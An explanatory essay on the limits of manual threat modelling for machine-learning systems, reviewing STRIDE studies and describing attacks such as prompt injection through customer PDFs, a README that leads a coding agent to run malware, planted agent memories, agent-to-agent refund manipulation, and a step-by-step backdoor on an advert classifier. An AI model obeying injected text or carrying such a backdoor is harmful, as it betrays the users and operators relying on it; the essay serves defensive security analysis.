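# Why manual threat modelling struggles with large machine-learning systems

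## What is threat modelling, and what does a machine-learning system add to it?

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to find out how an attacker could harm it, and deciding what to do about those dangers. Software teams do it mostly while a system is being designed or built, when fixing a flaw may require only redrawing a diagram. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners and academics, defines it under *What is threat modeling?* as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Analysts work from a drawing or description of the system, whereas penetration testers try to break into the running product.

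This work produces a threat model, a document that lists the system's parts, the threats to them and the planned responses. Researchers who study attacks use the term more narrowly, for their assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

Microsoft has had written methods for threat modelling since 1999, according to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. Adam Shostack, who worked on the practice there, went on to boil it down to four questions, and much of the field now organises the work around them:

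1. What are we building?
2. What can go wrong?
3. How will we respond to each threat?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

The wording has changed over the years. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?", because "building" suggests that a team must analyse the whole product every time, including finished parts, rather than just the part it is changing. Teams usually answer either version with a diagram.

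To answer "What can go wrong?", the team goes over the diagram and lists threats. Microsoft used to have its developers brainstorm them, and Shostack reports that they did a lot better once they had some structure to follow. The team then decides how to handle each threat. It can reduce the risk, remove it by dropping the feature, pass it to someone else or accept it. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up form that collects photographs of identity cards. If the company never looks at the photographs again, it is better off not collecting them than trying to protect them.

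Shostack words the last question as "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's group added "enough" with beginners in mind, but Shostack worries that the addition draws attention away from the long term. Either version is awkward to answer because a team has little to measure itself against. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues admitted in *Threat Modeling*, their 2006 article setting out Microsoft's method, that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

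Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. The development team, the product owner and an architect usually took part in threat modelling, and someone from the security team guided the session.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

The standard drawing, the data flow diagram, has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases), data flows (data moving between places) and outside parties (people and services that interact with the system but are not part of it). Security analysts add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data or control passes between parts that they trust to different degrees, such as a company's server and the public internet.

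An asset is anything in the system worth protecting, such as customer records. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen point out in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that the availability of a processing facility can also be an asset. The attack surface is the full set of points where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out or influence it.

Hernan and colleagues show the method on an invented company, Fabrikam, whose server collects accounting files from the sales staff and turns them into weekly reports. Their first diagram wrongly shows data going into the analysis database with nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned a reader, but somebody must read the results, and an attacker could get in through that person's access, so Hernan and colleagues add a reader to the diagram. They also redraw the sales staff's laptops as outside parties,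 because an attacker can connect to Fabrikam's server without using Fabrikam's software.

Once the diagram is settled, the analysts apply STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types whose initials spell its name. Each type violates a property the system should have. In the order of the letters, these properties are authentication, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorisation. Not every type applies to every kind of element, and the table below shows which types Hernan and colleagues and Scandariato and colleagues both pair with each kind.

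| Threat type | What the attacker does | Outside parties | Processes | Data stores | Data flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passes for another user or program | X | X | | |
| Tampering | Changes data or code without permission | | X | X | X |
| Repudiation | Does something and can later deny it | X | X | | |
| Information disclosure | Reads what they have no right to see | | X | X | X |
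| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable to its users | | X | X | X |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers meant for others | | X | | |

The analysts then take the elements one at a time. One of Fabrikam's data flows carries the list of sales computers allowed to submit figures. Under tampering, Hernan and colleagues note that an attacker could add a machine to the list and submit false sales, or delete one and stop a salesperson from registering any. The deletion might equally count as denial of service, but they advise analysts not to worry about the terminology. Under information disclosure, they note that competitors would like to see the list, as would employees who expect layoffs.

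Each cell in the table gives only a general threat, such as "tampering with a data flow", and an analyst still has to work out a concrete attack. For this step, the reference book on STRIDE has 12 "threat trees", which break general threats down into more specific ones, according to Scandariato and colleagues. Analysts decide which branches apply based on assumptions they wrote down at the start, for example that an attacker can listen in on the network. If an assumption is wrong, they can leave out a real threat without anyone noticing.

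Working through the whole table does not prove that a system is secure. Hernan and colleagues concede that parts which are each safe from spoofing may not be safe when combined. They say threats often appear only when systems are joined, because joining them tends to break the assumptions behind each one.

### A firm that lets a language model read its mail

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system run by a small or medium-sized company. The researchers tried three threat-modelling methods meant for generative AI on it and found gaps in all of them. The system receives e-mails from customers, many with PDF attachments, and produces market reports tailored to each customer. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, does much of the reading and writing.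 The company rents access to this model, which it did not train, through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. It uses other Microsoft products to move data between the steps and to draw the dashboards.

The diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. In words, it goes roughly like this. E-mails come in from customers, and the system checks them, for instance for duplicates. One process takes the attachments, reads the PDFs and passes on a status message and some metadata. Another takes the e-mails that survived the checks and extracts their content. Further along, a process prepares the company's own records, such as customer profiles and historical data, and hands them to the process that writes the reports. Customer registration and the dashboards make up the rest. The language model helps with four of these processes: reading PDFs, processing validated e-mails,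 preparing records and writing reports. (The paper's total for model-assisted components is three, but its analysis covers four.)

An analyst would draw at least two trust boundaries here. One separates the customers from the company, and every e-mail crosses it. Another separates the company from its model provider, and all of the model's input and output crosses it.

Under the STRIDE table, ten processes with six threat types each give 60 combinations, 27 flows with three each give 81, seven stores give 21 and two outside parties give 4. That is 166 combinations of element and threat type to consider, even for this modest system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed only the four model-assisted processes and the data flowing in and out of them.

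### What machine learning changes

The method so far is the same whether or not a process contains a model. The Fabrikam server and the e-mail system both take in files from outside and send out reports, so their diagrams would look alike, even though what is inside some of the circles differs.

In ordinary software, a developer writes the rules. A machine-learning algorithm infers them from large amounts of data, and the resulting model applies them to new inputs (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, *Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). Suppose the company had instead sorted its mail with a line of code that sends every message containing the word "invoice" to the accounts department. A reviewer could read that line, see how to fool it and correct it. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour is determined by its parameters, often billions of numbers, which the developers can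 change only indirectly, by changing the data or the training.

A machine-learning system gives attackers new targets and new places to interfere. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel list eight types of asset in an AI system: the inputs, the outputs, the details that come with an output (such as a confidence score), the datasets, the model's parameters, the criteria for testing the model, the results of those tests, and the hyperparameters (training settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate). Test results need protection because a report on where a model fails can also guide anyone who wants to make it fail.

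Threat modelling a machine-learning system also has to cover the model's life cycle. Somebody collects data, trains the model on it, tests the result, deploys it and often retrains it later on newer data. An attacker can act at any of these stages and see the effect much later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, describes an attempt to exploit retraining, in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to Google's Gmail to try to shift its spam filter, which kept learning from the mail it received. With language models, different organisations often carry out different stages. The company with the e-mail system sees only deployment. Other organisations collected the data and trained the model, so a diagram of the company's own 10 processes doesn't show those stages.

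Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that work through a model's learning or outputs, and of defences against them. Five families of attack matter most for what follows. The definitions paraphrase those of Vassilev and colleagues.

- In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to change what the model learns. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy up expired domains on the list and fill them with new content.
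- In evasion, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input so that the deployed model gets it wrong. The well-known example is a stop sign, slightly modified, that an image classifier takes for a speed limit sign.
- In model extraction, the attacker learns a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. A copy that performs about as well as the original is usually the realistic goal, since exact recovery is generally out of reach.
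- In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a "yes" already gives away a diagnosis.
- In prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them in place of, or on top of, the instructions from the application's designer. The injection is "indirect" when the text arrives through a document, web page or e-mail and not from the person using the model.

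Prompt injection is the family of attacks that best fits the e-mail system. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to the way language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. When the PDF process runs, the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's document as one stretch of text. If the document contains an instruction to record false figures or copy another customer's data into the report, the model may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues also describe prompt injection against e-mail programs with a built-in model, where a malicious message could make the model forward private mail to the attacker or send copies of the message to everyone in the user's address book.

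This attack is strange by the standards of the Fabrikam example because the attacker has to break so little. A customer sent a PDF, as customers are supposed to do, and nobody stole a password or altered a message on the network. Some of the other families concern this company less. For instance, extraction is mainly the provider's worry because the provider owns the model's parameters.

A machine-learning system also faces the conventional threats that any software can face. Someone could still steal an administrator's password and read the customer database. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stress that the two kinds of threat can enable each other, since an ordinary code-injection flaw might let an attacker rewrite a model's input and make a prompt injection possible. An analyst who covers only one kind will miss such combinations.

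Manual threat modelling is said to fail on large machine-learning systems for two reasons. The first is scale. The elements, the threats and the changes over a model's life multiply until there are too few experts to analyse them all. The second is knowledge. Many security practitioners have never studied machine learning, so they may examine a process that reads customers' PDFs and miss the threat of prompt injection. A company could have either problem without the other. It might have plenty of analysts but none who has heard of data poisoning, or it might have a single expert in both fields who doesn't have time to analyse the whole diagram.

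## How long does a manual threat model take, and how much does it miss?

Published figures on the hours that threat modelling takes are rare. *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) covers 20 typical projects that Toreon, a Belgian consultancy specialising in threat modelling, did for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Toreon's threat-modelling experts spent an average of about 69 hours on a project, with a standard deviation of 32 hours, so a project of 40 or 100 hours would not have been unusual.

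They also break down one project of 45 hours, where everyone involved already knew the process:

| Stage | Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Kick-off meeting | 3 |
| Diagram | Session with stakeholders | 7 |
| | Expert completes the diagram alone | 8 |
| Threats | Session with stakeholders | 8 |
| | Expert analyses and ranks the threats alone | 8 |
| Finish | Expert prepares the review | 4 |
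| | Colleague checks the result | 4 |
| | Review meeting | 3 |

Finding and ranking threats took 16 of the 45 hours, and the diagram took almost as long. Even a tool that found and ranked every threat instantly would have saved only about a third of the experts' time.

These figures leave out everyone else's hours. A Toreon project typically involves around ten people, including business owners, architects and developers, though they don't all come to every meeting. Meetings account for 21 of the 45 expert hours. If we guess that one expert ran the meetings and five other people attended them all, those five spent a total of 105 hours, more than twice the expert's total. Yskout and colleagues would not necessarily cut the meetings, because people use them to agree on what the system does and which risks matter. But people may have to spend this time again, because repeating the whole process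 is often the only practical way to revise a threat model later.

Yskout and colleagues did not measure how many threats the experts missed. Measuring that requires a separate list of threats to compare with the experts' results.

### Ten student teams and a newspaper

Scandariato and colleagues made such a list for a course they taught to master's students. They tested STRIDE, which is still the method most worth testing because 88% of respondents to a survey reported on the Shostack + Friends blog said it was part of their company's approach.

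In the first two years of the study, 41 students in 10 teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, used by journalists, advertisers and subscribers. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab, which was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft got (two hours at most). They had about ten days to finish the work at home. Teams could analyse all or part of the system, and their diagrams averaged 14.3 elements.

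The average team spent 25.1 person-hours, about half of them writing up the threats. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour excluding the write-up, and 0.9 including it.

To mark the reports, two of the researchers went through the threat trees in the STRIDE reference book and decided which branches applied to the newspaper system. A reported threat was correct, or a "true positive" (TP), if it matched one of those branches, fitted the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. Otherwise it was a "false positive" (FP). An applicable branch for which the team gave no example was a "false negative" (FN). The two markers worked separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They then calculated:

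- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- productivity = TP / hours worked

Team 4, for example, had four students and analysed the whole system. They reported 28 threats, of which 22 were correct, and missed another 38. Their precision was 22/28, or 0.79, and their recall was 22/60, or 0.37. Most of what they reported was right, but they left out nearly two thirds of the threats on the researchers' list.

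The averages for all ten teams were close to this, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.36, but two teams raised the average recall a lot. Team 9, which had the smallest diagram in the class (seven elements), found 53 of 55 threats, and Team 6 found 38 of 60. The other eight teams had an average recall of about 0.25. Team 4's recall of 0.37 was the third best of the ten.

Lack of time does not seem to explain why the teams missed so many threats, since the number of correct threats a team found had no clear link to the hours it spent. Scandariato and colleagues also checked the two categories with the most misses for particular threats that every team had overlooked, and found none. Their impression was that the sheer number of threats overwhelmed the teams. The trees contain 16 specific threats for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service, where the teams overlooked almost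 three times as many threats as they found.

The wrong answers followed a different pattern and were most common under repudiation, where the teams reported about as many wrong threats as correct ones. Many of these were too vague or unrealistic, and the researchers think the students had not understood the category. So even with conventional threats, there are signs that volume and lack of knowledge are both problems, although the evidence for each is partly the markers' impression.

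The students rated the first two steps of the method as easy and the other two as normal. When the researchers discussed the results with them at the final exams, the students seemed unaware of how many threats they had overlooked. In a real project, this would worry me more than the low recall itself, because a team that thinks it has finished will stop looking.

### The same system with a larger diagram

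In the third year, 16 new students in four teams added login and access controls to the newspaper system before running STRIDE on it. Their diagrams averaged 47.25 elements, about as many as the 46 in the e-mail system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe. The average team spent 73.75 hours. Productivity fell from 1.8 correct threats an hour to 0.5, precision from 0.81 to 0.76 and recall from 0.36 to 0.31.

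The teams spent about two thirds of those hours finding threats. At 0.5 correct threats an hour, that comes to roughly 25 per team. The earlier teams found an average of 21 in a third of the total time.

The evidence that bigger diagrams make analysts slower is weak. With only four teams, the drop in productivity was not statistically significant, and only one researcher marked the reports. The system had also changed in ways other than size. Once a system has logins, for instance, an analyst can no longer report their absence as an easy threat.

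An incomplete analysis can still be useful. When the four third-year teams wrote authentication requirements before using STRIDE, they all assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess credentials, sessions that expire and secure channels for sending passwords. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer with the system.

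### Professionals at two vehicle firms

The participants were students, so the results may not apply to professionals. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals, but those studies covered other tasks, such as estimating lead times.

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed seven professionals at a large vehicle manufacturer threat-modelling a system that lets truck drivers update their truck's control software from a phone. One team used STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a variant that some of the researchers had developed. In eSTRIDE, analysts first decide which assets matter most, then concentrate on the parts of the diagram that handle them. Each team had two three-hour sessions.

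The STRIDE team reported 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team reported 13, but 15 of the STRIDE team's threats were too vague to assess. One of them read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had agreed that this was possible without discussing how. That left the STRIDE team with 12 correct threats, 4 of them high-priority, while the eSTRIDE team had 13, 8 of them high-priority. Those 8 included all 4 that the STRIDE team had found.

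Precision depends heavily on whether vague threats count as errors. In 2019 the researchers set them aside, which gave the STRIDE team a perfect precision of 1. The 2021 journal version, *Finding Security Threats That Matter: Two Industrial Case Studies*, counted them as wrong, and the same team's precision dropped to 0.4.

The journal version adds a second firm, which develops and tests self-driving technology. Two teams of three analysed a simulator for testing vehicle components. The STRIDE team found 40 correct threats, 6 of them high-priority, and the eSTRIDE team found 32, of which 15 were high-priority.

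Tuma and colleagues did not measure recall, but comparing the teams gives an upper bound. At the second firm, the two teams found 17 different high-priority threats between them, and the STRIDE team found only 6 of these. At the first firm, the STRIDE team found 4 of 8. Both STRIDE teams therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats, and more if there were others that neither team found. Each result comes from a single team, and the researchers who scored the teams had a stake in eSTRIDE, though they checked doubtful cases with the firms. Still, student inexperience alone does not easily explain the low recall.

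### Does security expertise help?

Participants at the two firms also differed in expertise. At the vehicle manufacturer, most had security training or called themselves experts, although five of the seven had never taken part in a threat analysis session. At the second firm, the participants were developers who knew their system well but considered themselves security novices.

| | Security-trained staff | Security novices |
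|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, STRIDE / eSTRIDE | 3 / 2.6 | 5.7 / 5.6 |
| Precision, STRIDE / eSTRIDE | 0.4 / 1 | 0.8 / 0.7 |
| High-priority share of correct threats, STRIDE / eSTRIDE | 33% / 62% | 15% / 47% |

The novices were about twice as fast as the trained staff, but a smaller share of the threats they found was important. The trained staff argued at length about whether attacks were feasible and threw out many threats as a result, while the novices rarely did. In the STRIDE teams, which had to rank their threats, the novices often set priorities too high, and the researchers agreed with only 32% of their ratings, compared with 73% of the trained staff's.

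Tuma and colleagues conclude that expertise had a small effect. They suggest that a smaller organisation might let novices do the analysis and hire an expert to check it at the end. The expert could quickly strike out duplicates, which made up 18 of the novices' 26 wrong threats. Finding the threats the novices missed would be much more work, because the expert would have to go back over the diagram.

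The comparison between the firms is also weak. They analysed different systems, with diagrams averaging 42 elements at the first firm and 56 at the second, and the novices had longer training and five-hour rather than three-hour sessions. The study did not measure recall for each group, so it cannot show whether the trained staff overlooked fewer threats, the most important question for the limit of knowledge.

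### A repeat with 45 students

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested two variants of STRIDE on 110 students. In the "per-element" variant, analysts examine each part of the diagram by itself. In the "per-interaction" variant, they examine pairs of parts that exchange data. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who analysed a home monitoring system, nearly all of them in pairs.

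Precision was lower this time, at 0.40 for per-element and 0.43 for per-interaction, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original. The difference between the variants was not significant in either experiment, and the slightly more precise variant changed from per-element to per-interaction. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, but could not establish that they were.

Results varied widely between teams. One reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct, and two teams got nothing right. Some teams listed threats without describing them, and the markers counted these as wrong. The pairs also had less time and fewer people than the original teams. So STRIDE can't be expected to reach the newspaper study's precision of 0.81 in general. The repeat did not count missed threats, so it could not check the original experiment's finding of a significant difference in recall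 between the variants.

The productivity figures in these studies are easy to misread because the researchers counted hours differently. Scandariato and colleagues added up every team member's hours, so three people working together for an hour counted as three hours. Researchers in the later studies timed the team as a whole and would have counted one. The table converts the figures to correct threats per person-hour, including time spent writing up.

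| Study | Analysts | Correct threats per person-hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 student teams | 0.9 |
| Same study, third year | 4 student teams | 0.3 |
| Tuma and colleagues, vehicle manufacturer | 2 security-trained teams | 1.0 (STRIDE), 0.6 (eSTRIDE) |
| Same study, second firm | 2 novice teams | 1.9 (both methods) |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 22 student teams | 1.3 (per-element), 1.8 (per-interaction) |

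On this measure, the security-trained professionals were no faster than the students. The systems and marking rules differ too much for a ranking, but one or two correct threats per person-hour looks typical for the smaller exercises.

### Which threats were on the list?

A recall figure depends on the list of threats it is measured against. The newspaper study's list was lenient in one respect, because a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow got credit for eavesdropping on all of them. If the researchers had required teams to report every threat at every element, the list would have averaged 214 entries per team instead of about 60.

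But the list can make the misses look worse than they were, because it counted a trivial threat as much as a disastrous one. Half of the correct threats that the STRIDE team found at the vehicle manufacturer were low-priority, and a company could miss many of them without much harm. A recall of 0.36 therefore does not mean that 64% of the danger went unnoticed.

For machine learning, the bigger problem is that the threat trees come from a 2006 book and cover conventional threats. A team that used them on the e-mail system and found every threat they list would have a recall of 1, even if it missed prompt injection. If it did list prompt injection, it might get no credit, because a correct threat had to match a branch of a tree.

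In 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues still cited the newspaper study as evidence that STRIDE misses threats. However, none of these experiments was designed to measure how well analysts find ML-specific threats. Security practitioners who have never studied machine learning may well do worse than 0.36 on data poisoning or model extraction, but these studies give no figure for this.

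## Why does a large machine-learning system make the analysis so much bigger?

The e-mail system gave 166 combinations of element and threat type, but applying all six types to all 46 elements would have given 276. Mbaka and Tuma explain that STRIDE pairs each kind of element with only some threat types to limit "threat explosion", in which the number of threats becomes unmanageable. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a new threat-modelling method, lists threat explosion among STRIDE's well-documented weaknesses.

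Counted this way, though, the work grows steadily. Each new process adds six combinations and each new flow adds three, however big the diagram already is. Results from the students who analysed the newspaper system fit this pattern: the third-year diagrams had 3.3 times as many elements as the earlier ones and took 2.9 times as long to analyse. But there were only four third-year teams, and the newspaper system was ordinary software. No study seems to have timed manual threat modelling on machine-learning systems of increasing size, so the workload estimates below are only calculations.

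Machine learning adds elements to the diagram, mostly from the model's life cycle. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list six processes for assembling a dataset, such as selecting and validating the data, and five for training a model on it. If the e-mail company trained its own model and drew these 11 processes with one flow into each, that would add 99 combinations, for a total of 265.

Machine learning also adds questions about each element. Checking the four model-assisted processes for the five families of attack described earlier would add only 20 checks, but other lists of threats are longer. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 distinct threats collected from incident databases and research papers. Checking four processes for all of them would take 372 checks, more than twice the original 166.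 An analyst who understood the threats could dismiss many of them quickly.

### One attack across several organisations

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name three difficulties that matter more than a bigger diagram. First, the parts of an AI system increasingly run on separate infrastructures, each with its own hardware and software, and defenders have to look for weaknesses in all of them. Second, those weaknesses can combine, so defenders can't judge one by looking only at where they found it. Third, many companies use datasets and trained models from elsewhere and know little or nothing about how these were made.

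Their example of a backdoor attack involves all three difficulties. A backdoor is a kind of data poisoning that teaches a model to respond to a hidden signal. Here, the target is an image classifier that screens adverts for racism and political extremism:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a pattern of visual noise too faint for people to see.
2. The attacker gets images with this pattern into the training data, labelled as benign.
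3. The developer trains the classifier, which learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a benign advert.
4. The attacker puts the pattern on an extremist advert and submits it.
5. The classifier lets the advert through, and millions of people may see it.

The attacker needs access to both the training data and the finished classifier. Poisoning the data achieves nothing if the attacker can't afford the advertising space. Neither kind of access looks alarming by itself, since companies often train on public data and an advertising platform has to accept adverts.

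An attacker has less control over the model than over the dataset. Even someone who could rewrite the whole dataset would only influence the model's parameters, because the training algorithm computes them. The poisoned model then gives wrong results only for images that contain the trigger. The developer's tests would probably not reveal the problem, because the test images don't contain the trigger.

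An attacker could tamper with the training data in several ways. They could publish a poisoned dataset and hope that the developer downloads it, break into the servers that collect or store the data, or feed images into a stream that the developer uses for retraining. They could also compromise a software library that alters the images just before training. Developers rarely save these altered copies, which would take up a huge amount of storage, so nobody is likely to review them.

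Suppose that one company publishes the dataset, another trains the classifier and a third runs the advertising platform. Each could analyse its own system carefully and still see only part of the attack. The platform's analysts might know that a bought-in model could have a backdoor, but they couldn't inspect its training to check for one. The training company might not notice the backdoor either. According to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to record where public training data came from, which helps them check whether a reported poisoning attack affects them.

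### Counting the combinations

To find such attacks systematically, an analyst would have to check whether each weakness helps an attacker exploit any of the others. With n weaknesses, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered chains of three. Order matters because stealing a password to get into a database is a different attack from getting into a database to steal a password.

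| Weaknesses | Ordered pairs | Ordered chains of three | Hours at one minute per chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 720 | 12 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 | 114 |
| 40 | 1,560 | 59,280 | 988 |

Twenty weaknesses is not a lot, since the first student teams found an average of 21 correct threats in the newspaper system. But at a minute each, the chains of three alone would take 114 hours, while an entire project at Toreon takes an average of 69 expert hours.

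These totals are upper limits, because in most chains one step gives the attacker nothing that the next step requires. Evidence on how often real weaknesses can be chained comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called MCP servers.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examines 1,360 of these servers for an attack on private data that needs tools with three different capabilities. It found 370 servers with at least one tool useful to the attacker, but only two with all three capabilities. An analyst reviewing servers one at a time would find the complete attack only in those two, but a user who connected several of the others might accidentally combine all three capabilities. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) found that weaknesses in prompts occurred with weaknesses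 in tools in 78% of cases. Both papers show that the parts of an attack chain are common, but this is weaker evidence than a count of working chains.

Analysts who go through a diagram element by element can miss these combinations. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives this warning about a STRIDE analysis of equipment for monitoring power grids. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) goes further, arguing that no current approach deals with threats that arise from relationships between components. That claim seems too strong, because per-interaction STRIDE does examine pairs of elements that exchange data. But no single pair contains the whole backdoor attack, which runs through a dataset, a training process, a model and an advert.

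### What analysts leave out

Nobody can examine every chain, so analysts have to prune, ruling out combinations without looking at each one. Some ways of pruning are safer than others.

Researchers have struggled with this for years when drawing attack graphs, which map an attacker's possible routes through a network. If an attacker may or may not have each of k capabilities, there are 2<sup>k</sup> possible situations (*FASHION*, 2019), which is more than a million for 20 capabilities. According to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), graphs that list every situation are practical only for very small networks, partly because many of their paths differ only in the order of the steps.

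A common solution, described in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025), is to assume that attackers never lose a privilege once they have it. Researchers can then merge paths that gain the same privileges in different orders, so the graph grows polynomially instead of exponentially. The assumption is sometimes wrong, for instance when an attack crashes the server the attacker was using. But the error mostly adds attacks that wouldn't work, which is better than missing attacks that would.

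Narrowing the scope is riskier. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues looked only at the four model-assisted processes in the e-mail system and their ten flows, which under STRIDE would leave 54 of the 166 combinations. This made sense because they wanted to compare methods for generative AI. A company that limited its whole threat model in the same way would leave out all seven data stores and the dashboards. A malicious PDF might put a false figure into one of those stores and do no harm until a customer saw it on a dashboard weeks later.

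Analysts can also prune by importance, as the eSTRIDE teams did by starting from the critical assets. This worked well in Tuma and colleagues' study at the vehicle manufacturer, where the eSTRIDE team missed none of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found. Chains make importance harder to judge, because a step that matters a great deal to an attacker can look trivial to an analyst. For example, few analysts would give high priority to customers' ability to send PDFs.

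Pruning also depends on knowledge. An analyst who doesn't know that a language model may follow instructions in a document will see no connection between "customers can send PDFs" and "the model can read customer records", and will rule out the chain however much time they have.

### Tools, memory and messages between agents

The model in the e-mail system does fixed jobs at fixed points. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of what developers add to it, rather than the sum.

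If untrusted text can reach an agent in three places and the agent has four tools, there are 12 routes from text to tool. A fifth tool brings the total to 15, and a fourth place where text can enter then brings it to 20. These totals are a reasonable worst case because they assume that text from anywhere can trigger any tool. A company that uses separate agents to read web pages and make payments, and doesn't let them communicate, will have fewer routes.

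Tools create new dangers in combination. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends e-mails are each harmless alone, but together they can leak the files. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, identifies ten attack surfaces on a typical agent and describes five multi-step paths through them. In one example, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. The project's README file contains an attacker's instruction to download and run a malicious program. The assistant reads the file and may run the program with its own tools.

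Dehghantanha and Homayoun also suggest measuring the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the README example, the path has two steps, from the file to the model and from the model to the tool that runs programs. Analysts could use path length to decide which paths to examine first, although a longer path may still be easy to exploit.

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gave agents harmless memories from a five-day working week and then tried to plant malicious ones. The agents stored the planted text 98% of the time on average, though the rate was lower for two designs that rewrite material before saving it. When a harmless request came later, agents using ChatGPT and DeepSeek retrieved the planted memory about 94% of the time. Across all the models, agents acted on a retrieved memory about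 60% of the time. On a data flow diagram, the agent's memory is one more data store with only three STRIDE combinations, but an analyst would have to consider every later task in which the agent might use what it has stored.

Messages between agents cause a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a customer's attachment that instructs one agent to request a refund. That agent sends the request to a second agent, which pays the refund because the request came from another internal agent. An analyst who examined only the second agent might conclude that it is safe because it takes requests only from inside the company.

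With agents, analysts have to consider when an attack takes effect as well as where. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven agent-system layers and four timescales. The fastest attacks work within a single call to the model, while some of the slowest stay hidden in its parameters until triggered. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those contained documented attacks. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the grid shows how much an analyst could miss by considering only immediate attacks.

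### When the system changes

Teams typically do threat modelling once, during design or development, according to *Auspex* (2025), which presents an AI tool for the work. A machine-learning system can change a lot after that, and each kind of change can undermine the original conclusions in its own way:

- Retraining changes the model's parameters, so earlier tests of how easily an attacker can fool it may no longer hold. The new data may also contain poisoned or private records.
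- A new data source may come from an outside party that nobody considered before, and that party could use it for poisoning or prompt injection.
- A new tool gives an agent something else to do with all the text it already reads. A prompt injection that was once a nuisance might now move money.
- A supplier's update can make a model more likely to follow a malicious instruction, even though the customer's diagram hasn't changed at all.

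*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for continuous monitoring and periodic re-testing of systems that retrain or learn in use. ETSI requires developers and operators to do threat modelling for any risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting, at any stage of the life cycle. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and retest its security. It suggests that suppliers offer previews and versioned interfaces for their updates, so that customers can evaluate the new model before they depend on it.

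The frequency of such changes is easiest to measure for agents' tools, because MCP has a public registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the records of all 21,643 servers in it. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web addresses, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The protocol doesn't alert users when a server they have already installed moves. The registry doesn't record what each server's tools do, so Kraishan could not count changes to the tools themselves.

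Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. About three quarters never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. These results roughly agree with Kraishan's 51.1%, which leaves out servers with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, Kraishan's figure is about 21%, close to the quarter that Bharti saw change. Most tools are therefore fairly stable from month to month, at least in their registry entries.

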